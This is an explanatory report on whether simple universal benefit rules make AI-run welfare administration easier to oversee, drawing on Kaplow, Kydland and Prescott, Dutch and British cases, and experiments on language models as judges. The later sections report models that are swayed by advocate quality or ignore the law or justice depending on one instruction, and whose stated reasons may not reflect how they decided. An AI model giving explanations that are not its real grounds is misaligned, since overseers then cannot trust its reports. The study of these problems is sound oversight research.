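# Do Simple Universal Rules Make AI-Run Public Administration Easier to Oversee?

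## The choice between simple rules and case-by-case judgement

For every claim, welfare agencies must decide whether the claimant qualifies, how much to pay and whether the case needs a closer look. Governments increasingly hand parts of this work to software, including artificial intelligence (AI). One proposal for keeping such systems under control is to give them simpler decisions to make. Legislators would replace case-by-case judgement and means tests, which make a payment depend on income, savings or both, with a few rules that cover everyone in a broad group, such as all resident children. Supporters expect people to be able to check a short rule with few exceptions even when a machine applies it millions of times. Opponents object that money goes to families who do not need it, and that the rules do not provide for families whose troubles legislators did not foresee.

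The proposal responds to a problem of scale. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most benefits in Great Britain, serves around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26, according to *DWP's approach to innovation*, an October 2026 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor. Reviewing claims one at a time is slow at that scale. In DWP's Targeted Case Review programme, staff recheck existing claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. By March 2025 the programme had around 6,000 staff and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Computers are faster, and *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that they decide some 90% of the 11 million Dutch income tax returns each year. An auditor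 who read a thousand of those decisions would have seen about one in ten thousand of them.

Claimants also use AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which AI may have helped increase the number or length of submissions to government. For instance, some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan expect the near-term risk to be highest for services that are financially attractive and complex. This is a second argument for simple rules, since a payment with a short rule leaves less for AI to write about. There is still little evidence of how much of any given surge AI caused.

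### Four properties that the debate merges

People who argue about simple rules tend to treat four separate questions as one. The first is how much discretion the decider has, meaning lawful freedom to choose between results on the same facts. The second is how many facts about a person the rule needs and how many of its exceptions interact. The third is whether the payment depends on income or savings. The fourth is who or what applies the rule, which could be an officer, an officer using a computer, or a machine alone.

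Rules and standards differ in how much discretion they leave to the decision-maker. A rule sets in advance what result follows from the facts ("pay £100 a month for each resident child"). A standard leaves the decision-maker to judge each case against a general aim ("pay what is reasonable in the circumstances"). A means test can be a strict rule, because the distinction does not depend on whether income is considered.

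Universal Credit, a British benefit, relies mostly on fixed rules. Earnings above any set allowance reduce the award by 55p in the pound, and savings of more than £16,000 normally rule a claim out. Officers must use judgement on some questions, such as whether two people live as a couple or whether someone is well enough to work, but most of the calculation is arithmetic, and they cannot change the 55p rate out of sympathy for a claimant. Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, depends much more on judgement. Income and savings do not affect eligibility. The award depends on how well a person can cook, wash or get about, and on whether they can do so safely, repeatedly and to an acceptable standard. Two careful assessors may disagree about this.

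The Dutch student grant shows that a programme can remove nearly all official discretion and still take account of applicants' means. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials for decades judged for themselves whether a student was gifted and whether the student was poor. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. By 1986 a detailed statute and a computer had replaced nearly all of this judgement, but the scheme still took account of means, later using income data from the tax authority.

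Dutch child benefit has no means test and depends on few facts. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decided 77% of cases in 2014. Civil servants applied the same rule in the remaining cases, where either the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or the case had an international element and the database lacked the data.

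Taking judgement away from officers does not guarantee a simple rule. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home-care benefits under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes Kevin De Liban, who sued the state over the algorithm and won, as saying that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". De Liban was the state's opponent in court, but his complaint is specific, and it concerns the algorithm's complexity, not officers' discretion.

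### Programmes A and B

Two hypothetical programmes help to distinguish these properties. Programme A pays £100 a month for every resident child. Programme B starts from the same £100, reduces it according to the claimant's income, savings and partner's earnings, and lets an officer add a hardship payment.

Under Programme A, a family with two children gets £200 a month, and anyone who knows that the children exist and live in the country can confirm the amount. The same family might get £200, £60 or nothing under Programme B, plus whatever an officer thinks their circumstances deserve. The facts that determine the payment under A change only a few times in a childhood, when the child is born, moves abroad or reaches the age limit, while those under B can change every month. One of the facts needed for B, whether the claimant has a partner, is also awkward to establish.

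A and B differ at once in discretion, in the number of facts they require and in whether they depend on income. They are useful illustrations but would make a poor experiment, because if B proves harder to oversee, the cause could be the hardship payment, the means test or the number of facts. It helps to imagine two variants. B without the hardship payment is a means test run entirely by rule, and A with a hardship payment is a universal programme that includes discretion. Clerks or computers could run any of these.

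### What an overseer has to do

Oversight means checking, correcting and, where needed, stopping the system that makes decisions, and the people or tools that do it have to be independent of that system. For a benefit the work falls into five tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Check the rule. Before any money goes out, someone works through what the rule will do to different families and whether its makers want that. Programme A fits on one line. With B the overseer has to see how income, savings and a partner's earnings combine.
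2. Check its application. Given the facts on file, did the system reach the result that the rule requires? For A this is multiplication. For B's hardship payment there is no single right figure to compare with.
3. Check the facts. A flawless calculation on last year's earnings still gives a wrong payment, and so does one that counts a child who has emigrated.
4. Audit payments. Someone draws payments from the whole run, before or after the money leaves, and looks for errors that the earlier checks missed.
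5. Correct mistakes. The agency makes up what it underpaid, decides what to do about what it overpaid and, where the fault lies in the rule or the code, changes it for everybody.

Replacing B with A shortens the rule and the list of facts, but it reduces some of the other work much less. Zouridis and colleagues studied Dutch child benefit and income tax and found that the computer systems had trouble applying corrections retroactively. When staff retracted a decision, they sometimes could not delete its code from the database and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Meanwhile, other agencies reused the data. The child benefit decision, for example, goes to a body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers then start preparing a claim for that supplement. A mistake in a programme like A can therefore cause a mistake in a programme like B.

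### How discretion moved from officers to designers

The older worry about public administration concerned front-line staff. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that policy "is actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers", by which he meant public employees who deal with citizens directly and have real discretion over benefits or penalties. They have too many cases and rules that do not quite fit, so they invent routines to cope, and those routines become the policy that citizens experience.

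Bovens and Zouridis studied what happened to these workers once computers arrived, with student grants as one of their two cases. The first machines, in the mid-1960s, only stored information and printed the officer's decision. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. To print letters from a template, officials had to sort decisions into categories. They could then assess more and more cases by a standard method, and because they now knew exactly which information to collect, they could standardise the form too. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, so students dealt with a human decision-maker only if they lodged an objection.

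Bovens and Zouridis call the early arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle cases, but through a computer that structures the work. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases, and the key employees are the people who design and link the systems. These designers have discretion of their own, because a statute never settles everything that a program needs settled. The Dutch designers had to turn the law on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. Programme A would raise the same difficulty with the word "resident". Somebody would have to decide how many nights a child may spend abroad and still count as resident, and whether a child at boarding school in another country counts. A designer's mistake would affect every such family, not just those whose cases one officer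 handles.

Automation brought real gains. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an expert system's decision is not influenced by whether the applicant came by car. They cite research in comparable agencies that found a strong rise in the legal quality of decisions when software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors came where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. But automation also made decisions more rigid. Dutch prosecutors used to be able to reduce a speeding fine if the driver could show that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that began in 1990, the fine is fixed and the law no longer permits the reduction. Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a front-line officer could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule requires someone to redesign the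 system.

Only some discretion moves to the system's designers, where an overseer could inspect it in one place. The rest stays with front-line staff and becomes harder to see. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) recounts a Dutch study of subsidy allocation in which the computer recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. Staff can also shape a result by choosing what information to enter. The designers' discretion can be hard to inspect too, even though it should be written down in code. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems virtually untraceable, because programmers had added to the software for so many years that not even IT experts could separate the rules from the rest of the process. Child benefit is about as close to Programme A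 as a real scheme gets, so a short rule in law evidently does not ensure that the rule is legible in the software.

### Three kinds of automated system

The phrase "AI in welfare" covers machines that give an overseer quite different things to check.

A rule engine is a program that applies coded rules and always gives the same output for the same input. The Dutch child benefit and tax systems work this way, and many specialists would not call them AI. Rule engines suit law with an if/then structure, and some legal systems allow fully automatic decisions only where no judgement is needed. In February 2026 the British minister Andrew Western confirmed that the Department for Work and Pensions uses automated decision-making "in some areas", but he did not describe the technology (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The department tells claimants when a computer may have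 decided their case and how to ask for a person to review it.

A risk-scoring model uses past cases to estimate a probability, rather than working out what anyone is owed. DWP's main example is advances, the loans that new Universal Credit claimants can request while they wait for a first payment. There were 1.4 million of them in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, the model estimates the chance that a request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no score and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also includes a random control group for comparison, and the model is about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection. In the same record, DWP says that a human makes every payment decision, but it also compares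 delays with those for requests "that are approved automatically". Some low-scoring requests therefore seem to be approved without anyone reading them, and an overseer would want to examine those as well.

In a fairness assessment for the same year, DWP described this as its only machine-learning model in live service at scale. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, in a written answer, the department had denied using AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The denial is consistent with the use of these models, because checking a payment or reviewing a claim is not a fraud investigation, although they may feel the same to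 a claimant whose money is late.

American states have a financial reason to buy such tools, because a federal law will make most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more in food assistance (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) pay part of the cost of benefits. Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that gives potential errors a risk score, and West Virginia expects to have the same product fully running by early 2027, according to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026). Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators and checks cases before approval. In three months it made 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 a review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. Officials in all three states say that caseworkers still decide.

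A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read a law and a case file and propose or make a decision. When it can also act, by looking up records or writing to the claimant, people call it an agent. Unlike a rule engine, a language model can work with a standard. No programmer could list in advance every misfortune that should justify a hardship payment under Programme B, but a language model can read a letter about a broken boiler and a sick child and suggest a sum. It may suggest a different sum if it reads the same letter again. The student grant lost its standards partly because the computers of the time needed explicit rules. With language models, a government could automate B as it stands, including the hardship payment, so the case for something like A has to rest on whether people can oversee the system.

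So far governments use language models mostly for tasks surrounding decisions rather than for making them. Some US states have chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, Axios reported in June 2026. In Britain, a DWP official, Marlon Woodley, won a civil service competition in May 2026 with a plan for an assistant to help caseworkers make benefit decisions faster and more accurately. The prize was £50,000 of technical support to bring the idea closer to use (Horton, 2026, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*).

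## Why rules are thought easier to oversee, and what AI changes

The main arguments for rules are older than AI. The first is that a rule takes more work to write but less work to apply to each decision, which matters if human judgement is slow and expensive. The second is that a government that has bound itself to a rule cannot easily go back on its promises, which matters if the people exercising judgement will give way under pressure. A language model that decides a hardship claim in seconds changes the first assumption more than the second.

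### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about whether to work out what the law requires before people act or afterwards. In his water pollution example, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release, and someone has to pay for the studies behind the list. A standard bans "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later whether a particular chemical was hazardous. Kaplow therefore argues that rules tend to cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

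Drafters write a rule once, while people have to decide every case, so whether a rule is worth writing depends largely on the number of cases. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) compares the fluids that dry cleaners and garages throw away with chemicals that hardly anyone uses. Thousands of small firms handle the common fluids, and without a rule listing them, each firm would have to investigate their effects. For a rare chemical, drafters might study a situation that never arises. Benefits administration resembles the case of the common fluids, since an agency answers the same few questions about millions of people.

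The total cost of either a rule or a standard can be written as

F + N(c + a·v)

where F is the cost of drafting, N is the number of cases, c is the cost of deciding one case, a is the share of cases that somebody audits and v is the cost of auditing one. Kaplow's comparison concerns the first three. The audit term is an addition to his idea, needed because a cheap decision may still be expensive to check. The rule becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds its extra drafting cost divided by what it saves on each case.

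Suppose the rule costs £900,000 more to draft than the standard (all numbers here are invented). Deciding a case costs £2 under the rule and £50 under the standard, because under the standard an officer has to read the file and think about it. Without audits, the rule saves £48 a case and recovers its extra drafting cost after 18,750 cases. If AI cuts the cost of deciding a case under the standard to £3, the rule saves only £1 a case and takes 900,000 cases to recover that cost.

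If the agency audits 5% of cases, and each audit costs £1 under the rule and £40 under the standard, the average cost per case is £2.05 under the rule and £5 under the standard. This lowers the break-even point again, to about 305,000 cases, above which the rule is cheaper.

| Who applies the standard, and share audited | Rule, cost per case | Standard, cost per case | Rule is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
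| Officers, no audits | £2.00 | £50.00 | 18,750 cases |
| AI, no audits | £2.00 | £3.00 | 900,000 cases |
| AI, 1% audited | £2.01 | £3.40 | about 647,000 cases |
| AI, 5% audited | £2.05 | £5.00 | about 305,000 cases |

If officers decided cases and 5% were audited, the standard would cost £52 a case, including £2 for audits. If AI decided them, audits would still cost £2, but the total would be £5. Audits would rise from about 4% of the cost to 40% without becoming more expensive, which would make them an obvious place to look for savings. An agency that cut its audits from 5% of cases to 1% would make the standard look much more affordable without making it any easier to check.

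AI could lower the other costs too. If software cut the cost of auditing a standard from £40 to £4, with everything else as in the last row, the rule would need about 783,000 cases to be cheaper than the standard. If AI instead helped officials draft, and cut the rule's extra drafting cost to £90,000, about 30,500 cases would be enough. Whether AI favours rules or standards therefore depends on which gets cheaper fastest: drafting, deciding or auditing. So far, deciding is the easiest of the three to hand over to AI.

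Two of Kaplow's qualifications matter for benefits. He wrote mainly about laws that steer behaviour, such as pollution law, where people need to know the law before they act. Benefit decisions come before payment anyway, so he accepts that the difference between settling the law in advance and settling it afterwards may disappear. The remaining advantage is answering a question once for a whole class of people, which he calls "wholesale" decision-making. He also thinks precision is worth more in these decisions, because the result directly affects what happens next. The formula omits this, so it counts a £2 decision as cheap even if it leaves a family without heating.

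The other qualification is that a rule need not be simple. Kaplow points out that for standards to take more account of circumstances, as people often assume they do, deciders would have to spend almost unlimited effort on each case. A tax code draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax bill. The cost argument therefore supports Programme B without its hardship payment as much as it supports Programme A. It supports a short rule only if each further distinction adds to the cost of drafting and applying the rule. Kaplow agrees that it does, but he wants lawmakers to find the right level of detail, not the lowest. A single speed limit for every road, for example, would be simple but too crude.

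Clear rules also have a drawback for the overseer, because claimants can read them too. Someone who knows the savings limit for Universal Credit knows exactly how much to hide. Kaplow makes the same point about tax evasion, where setting out the law in more detail in advance can help people get around it. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) examines what happens when a state cannot afford to enforce its laws. People can see fairly clearly when the state fails to enforce a rule, and can then break it to some extent with impunity, but they are less sure when it fails to enforce a standard, and some go on complying. However, an auditor or a journalist can also see more easily when nobody is enforcing a rule.

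### Rules as a way of keeping promises

The second argument comes from monetary policy. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can mean well, understand the economy and choose the best action at every moment, and still get a worse result than if it had committed to a rule in advance. Work on this problem later won Kydland and Prescott a Nobel prize.

Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government says it will not pay for flood defences there, but people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

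Inflation works in a similar way. In the model that Kydland and Prescott use, unemployment is

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government with a free hand is therefore tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People understand the temptation and start to expect the inflation, at which point the two terms in the bracket cancel out. The country ends up with the natural rate of unemployment and higher prices. If the government had been unable to depart from stable prices, unemployment would have been the same and inflation lower.

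*"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) gives two conditions for the problem to arise: people's choices today must depend on what they expect the government to do later, and those choices must affect others. Programme B's hardship payment can meet both. Suppose the agency announces that it will not help anyone who has spent their savings carelessly. When a family with no savings and no heating then writes in, the officer will want to help them, and probably should. People who foresee this have a little less reason to save, and taxpayers bear the cost.

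This is the flood plain problem again, but probably a weak version of it, because few people plan an illness or a broken boiler around a payment that an officer may or may not grant. The argument also applies equally to A and to a means test without discretion, since Universal Credit's 55p reduction binds an officer as firmly as £100 a child does. Both figures bind only the officer, because a legislature can change either one next year.

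Two of Stokey's other arguments carry over better. The first concerns how easily outsiders can observe what a government is doing. She compares a central bank that fixes an exchange rate with one that sets the growth of the money supply. The public can see the exchange rate directly but has to infer money growth from inflation, which also changes for other reasons. The exchange rate may be less closely tied to inflation, which is what people care about, but Stokey shows that being easy to monitor can outweigh this disadvantage. Programme A makes a similar trade-off. The number of children in a family is a less accurate guide to its needs than income, savings and an officer's judgement together, but outsiders can much more easily check whether a payment based on it is correct.

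The second argument is that rules protect against bad decision-makers. A rule that is hard to change limits the damage a short-sighted or incompetent government can do, while taking only a little flexibility away from a good one. In Stokey's model, a simple rule is worth having if bad governments are likely enough. The same reasoning seems to apply to a language model of uncertain quality. If a faulty language model can only decide whether to pay someone £100, the harm it can do is limited and fairly easy to see. If it is given a hardship budget and a general aim, it can go wrong in many more ways.

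### The case for tailored law

Some legal scholars argue instead that if machines can handle any amount of detail, lawmakers no longer need to settle for crude rules, and simplicity loses much of its value.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) expect a new form of law called the micro-directive. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every possible situation. Citizens would receive only the command that applied to them. In principle, each command would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard.

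In *Personalized law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) go further and would vary the law from person to person. Courts often judge conduct by what a "reasonable person" would have done, and they would replace this standard with a "reasonable you". Skilled doctors would have to meet a higher standard of care than less skilled ones, and vulnerable consumers would get stronger protection. In a lecture on the book, also titled *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar (2022) added that the age at which someone may drive or buy alcohol could depend on their own risk, and that criminal fines could rise with income.

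Kaplow's framework gives this view some support. He thinks precision is worth more when information is easy to get and people's situations differ a lot. Families do differ, and AI makes some kinds of information easier to get. Means tests are an old and rather rough kind of personalised law. A tailored version of Programme A might pay £63 for one child and £141 for another, based on rent, health, local prices and other predictors of need. Each family would get one clear figure, and less money would go to people who could manage without it.

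This system's simplicity does not help the overseer. A family needs to understand only its own command, but someone checking the rule has to understand how the machine produced all of them. The catalogue is too long to read, so they would have to check the goal and the method of prediction instead. With Programme A, a parliament can debate whether £100 is enough. With the tailored version, it can debate the goal of relieving need, but the amounts come from a model, and a member who thinks £63 is too low for a particular child has no line in the statute to amend. Arkansas had much the same problem with its home-care algorithm.

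A tailored system also needs many more facts about each person, and somebody has to collect them and keep them up to date. UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* raises the related worries that such laws would invade people's privacy, preserve existing biases and reward those who learn to game the system. Gaming is a problem for benefits because, if a payment depends on fifty facts, claimants can try to adjust any of them.

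If the agency freezes the catalogue, an auditor can still enter the same facts and confirm that they produce the same figure. This lets the overseer check application, the second of the five tasks, but tailoring makes the first task, checking the rule itself, much harder.

### Judges and language models under a rule and a standard

Rules have traditionally been favored largely because people believe they hold decision-makers to the law better than standards do. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) tested this belief on 61 US federal judges. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide a realistic but fictitious case about a car accident. The crash happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied.

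Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others imagined that they sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which of two states the accident happened in and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

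Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than 50% of the time under the standard. Nearly a quarter of decisions departed from the rule, even though it fits in one sentence. Sympathy had no detectable effect. There were only seven or eight judges for each version of the case, and Klerman and Spamann conclude that there is "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do. In their summary for a blog post by Lutzi (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they add that judges who had the standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule anyway, which helps to explain the low figure under the standard.

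In the paper *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago then gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. So did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although some other models made errors. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the same contrast between inconsistent judges and consistent models. If the result holds more widely, rules lose one of their traditional advantages when a strong model decides cases, because it follows a standard as closely as a rule.

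Posner and Saran kept Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law, though they accept that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives. To score the South Dakota answers, they had to decide beforehand which answer was right. That is reasonable for this standard, because lawyers broadly agree on what it requires when both parties live in the same state. But it means the experiment tested a standard with a known right answer, which "pay what is reasonable in the circumstances" does not have. The case also depended on a single legal question, so it provides little evidence of how models handle exceptions nested inside other exceptions.

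An earlier experiment suggested that models follow the law closely. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had previously decided. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Rewording the instructions did not make the model behave more like a judge. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was clearly better than the judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, highlight the paper's argument that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result.

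Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the tension between following the law and doing justice. They ran six experiments with short written cases, about 50,000 decisions in all, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. People tended to balance the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. The models instead largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

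Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference, although agencies rely on both to guide human officers. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers asked them to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. They were still much more rigid than people. These three models are now more than a year old, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were at least as strict in the accident case.

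This suggests that Programme B's decisions would depend heavily on one line of the model's instructions. If officials told it to apply the hardship rules, it might refuse the family with the broken boiler because boilers are not on the list. If they told it to be fair, it might ignore the limits parliament had set. Either way, the officers' discretion would pass to whoever wrote that line, as it passed to the designers of the Dutch student grant system.

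### Whether consistent answers can be checked

An answer is consistent if the same system gives it again when given the same case. It is checkable if someone independent of the system, with the same facts and the same law, can tell whether it is right. Consistency and checkability usually occur together under a rule, so people rarely distinguish them. But under a standard, a model can be perfectly consistent even though an auditor has no way to tell whether its answers are correct.

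AI models are not always consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 hard questions from real cases and asked models which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer when given the same question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Those models are old, and Katz and Zamir found much less variation in their models than in people. The results may also differ because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose questions on which the arguments were close, as they will be in many hardship claims.

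Even when a model sentences criminals consistently, there may be no independent standard for checking whether its sentences are right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. But the researchers had no better measure of accuracy than the judges' average sentence, so a model that matched it would score well even if the judges as a group were too harsh.

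A steady model can also respond consistently to the wrong thing, such as the quality of the advocate. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes experiments in which Suttle and David Lillis had AI "advocates" of differing quality argue both sides of appeals that had divided real judges. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, and other models made a total of 24,000 decisions about who should win. The quality of the advocate affected the result in all 20 set-ups. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time in a typical pairing. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model that was judging.

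Suttle warns that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to persuade, and a hardship claim usually has no advocate on the other side. Even so, the result is a problem for Programme B, though not for Programme A, where a claimant's letter makes no difference. Under Programme B, two families with the same broken boiler could get different amounts because one had a better AI system to write its letter. An auditor who reran each claim would get the same two amounts and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

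The model's explanation may not show how it reached its decision either. Agencies can ask for reasons with every decision, and a language model will produce fluent ones. But Posner said of such reasons in his lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to the University of Chicago Law School. Human officers also give reasons that were not their real ones. An auditor can assess either kind of explanation as an argument, but cannot treat it as a record of how the decision was made.

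Consistency is still useful because it allows checks that would not work with human officers. An auditor can change only the claimant's name on a hardship claim, or rewrite the letter in worse English with the same facts, and see whether the payment changes. An officer would recognise the repeated claim or be in a different mood by the second reading, whereas a stable model allows a clean comparison. In *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes judging AI decisions of this kind on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. An overseer can learn quite a lot from these tests about consistency, bias and sensitivity to the facts, but much less about accuracy, because someone still has to decide what the right payment would have been.

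The £1 audit of a rule and the £40 audit of a standard, compared earlier, therefore provide different information. The agency learns from the first whether the payment was right, but gets only a second opinion from the other. If the reviewer would have paid £120 and the model paid £80, the agency still has to decide what to do about the difference. Auditing more cases would show how often the reviewer and the model disagree, but not which of them is mistaken.

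One solution is to turn the model's consistent decisions into law. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, and he treats a standard as rule-like when everyone already knows how the decider will apply it. By that test, a model that always pays £80 for a broken boiler already follows a rule of sorts. But nobody has enacted that rule, and it may change when the supplier updates the model. Officials could study a few thousand of the model's decisions, work out what it is paying for, and publish the amounts they agree with as a tariff. Auditors could then check those payments against the tariff. Claims outside the tariff would still need judgement, and the agency could give them to people.

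## Laws that allow automated decisions only where no judgement is needed

The Danish Agency for Digitisation's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* already gives ministries instructions for turning settled judgement into rules, though it starts from officials' decisions, not a model's. A ministry can study how officials have used their discretion over a benefit, write the usual outcomes into law as fixed criteria, and keep discretion for a "residual group" of people who do not fit them. Denmark treats this as good drafting practice, while Finland and Germany go further and restrict what a machine may decide alone. The European Union regulates the automated system and leaves the benefit rule unchanged.

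### Denmark's failed debt-collection system

Much of Denmark's interest in the subject comes from an expensive failure. In 2003 five sets of public bodies, including the police and city councils, collected debts owed to the public, using the equivalent of 2,300 full-time staff. The government wanted to move the work to the tax service, which could deduct repayments from people's wages automatically and send fewer bailiffs. Work on the new system, known as EFI, started in 2005 and was due to finish by 2007, but the system was not introduced until 2013. In 2015 debt collection stopped because errors in the system had led to potentially unlawful decisions, and in 2017 the government decided to scrap it and start again, beginning with the legislation. *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (Gøtze, 2024) reports an estimate of 1.5 billion kroner,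 about €200 million, for the recovery work alone.

Olsen (2020), an adviser at the Danish agency, puts much of the blame on the law in the presentation *Digital-ready legislation*. Each type of debt had its own interest rate, time limit, fees and rights of appeal, and its own rules on when the state could withhold wages or tax refunds. If someone owed a fine, a student loan and back tax, the system had to track three time limits, add interest at three rates and work out which debts it could take from that month's pay.

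Most of the rules EFI had to apply need no judgement. A programmer can code three interest rates as easily as one, and a program can check a time limit by comparing dates. The trouble came from the number of rules and the way they combined, so EFI is evidence for simple and uniform rules more than for removing discretion. But Olsen gives incomplete and inconsistent records as a second cause, so the evidence for simple rules is not clear either. A single time limit for all debts would not have helped if nobody had recorded when a debt began.

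### The 2018 agreement and its evaluations

In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready" from that July. Ministries must now assess bills against seven principles. The two most relevant here are that rules should be simple and clear, and that they should make automated processing possible, which usually means using objective criteria. The others cover digital communication, shared concepts and data, data security, using existing public IT systems, and preventing fraud and error. A government secretariat comments on draft bills, but a ministry can depart from a principle if it explains why in the notes to the bill.

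An objective criterion is one that anyone with the facts can apply without interpretation. The guidance gives "more than 250 calendar days per year" as an objective alternative to "majority of the year", which leaves room for argument. Such a change of wording can easily change the rule, and so change a person's result without any official making a decision about them. Most people would take the majority of a year to mean 183 days or more, so someone who spent 200 days in Denmark would pass the "majority" test but fail the 250-day test.

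The agency's main example is a payment much like Programme A. In August 2020, to help the economy through the pandemic, a majority in parliament agreed to give 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received one of several benefits for April that year, such as a pension or a student grant. The state paid 2.2 million people over eight days, and anyone the registers had missed could apply. The rule depended on only one fact about each person, but that fact was the result of earlier decisions about age, income or fitness for work. The payment was simple partly because other offices had already made these harder decisions, and any mistakes in them carried over into the list of recipients.

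The Danish Agency for Digitisation's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) gave a mostly favourable account of the reform after three years. The secretariat evaluated its own programme. It interviewed 8 of the 16 senior officials it had invited, received replies from 30 of 60 interest organisations and researchers, and got completed questionnaires from 36 of 87 legislative drafters. Four or five of the senior officials (57% to 71%) thought the reform had helped at least to some extent with each of its aims: legal certainty, efficient and secure administration, and an easier everyday life for the public. About half of the organisations and researchers thought so too, and between 17% and 30% did not know.

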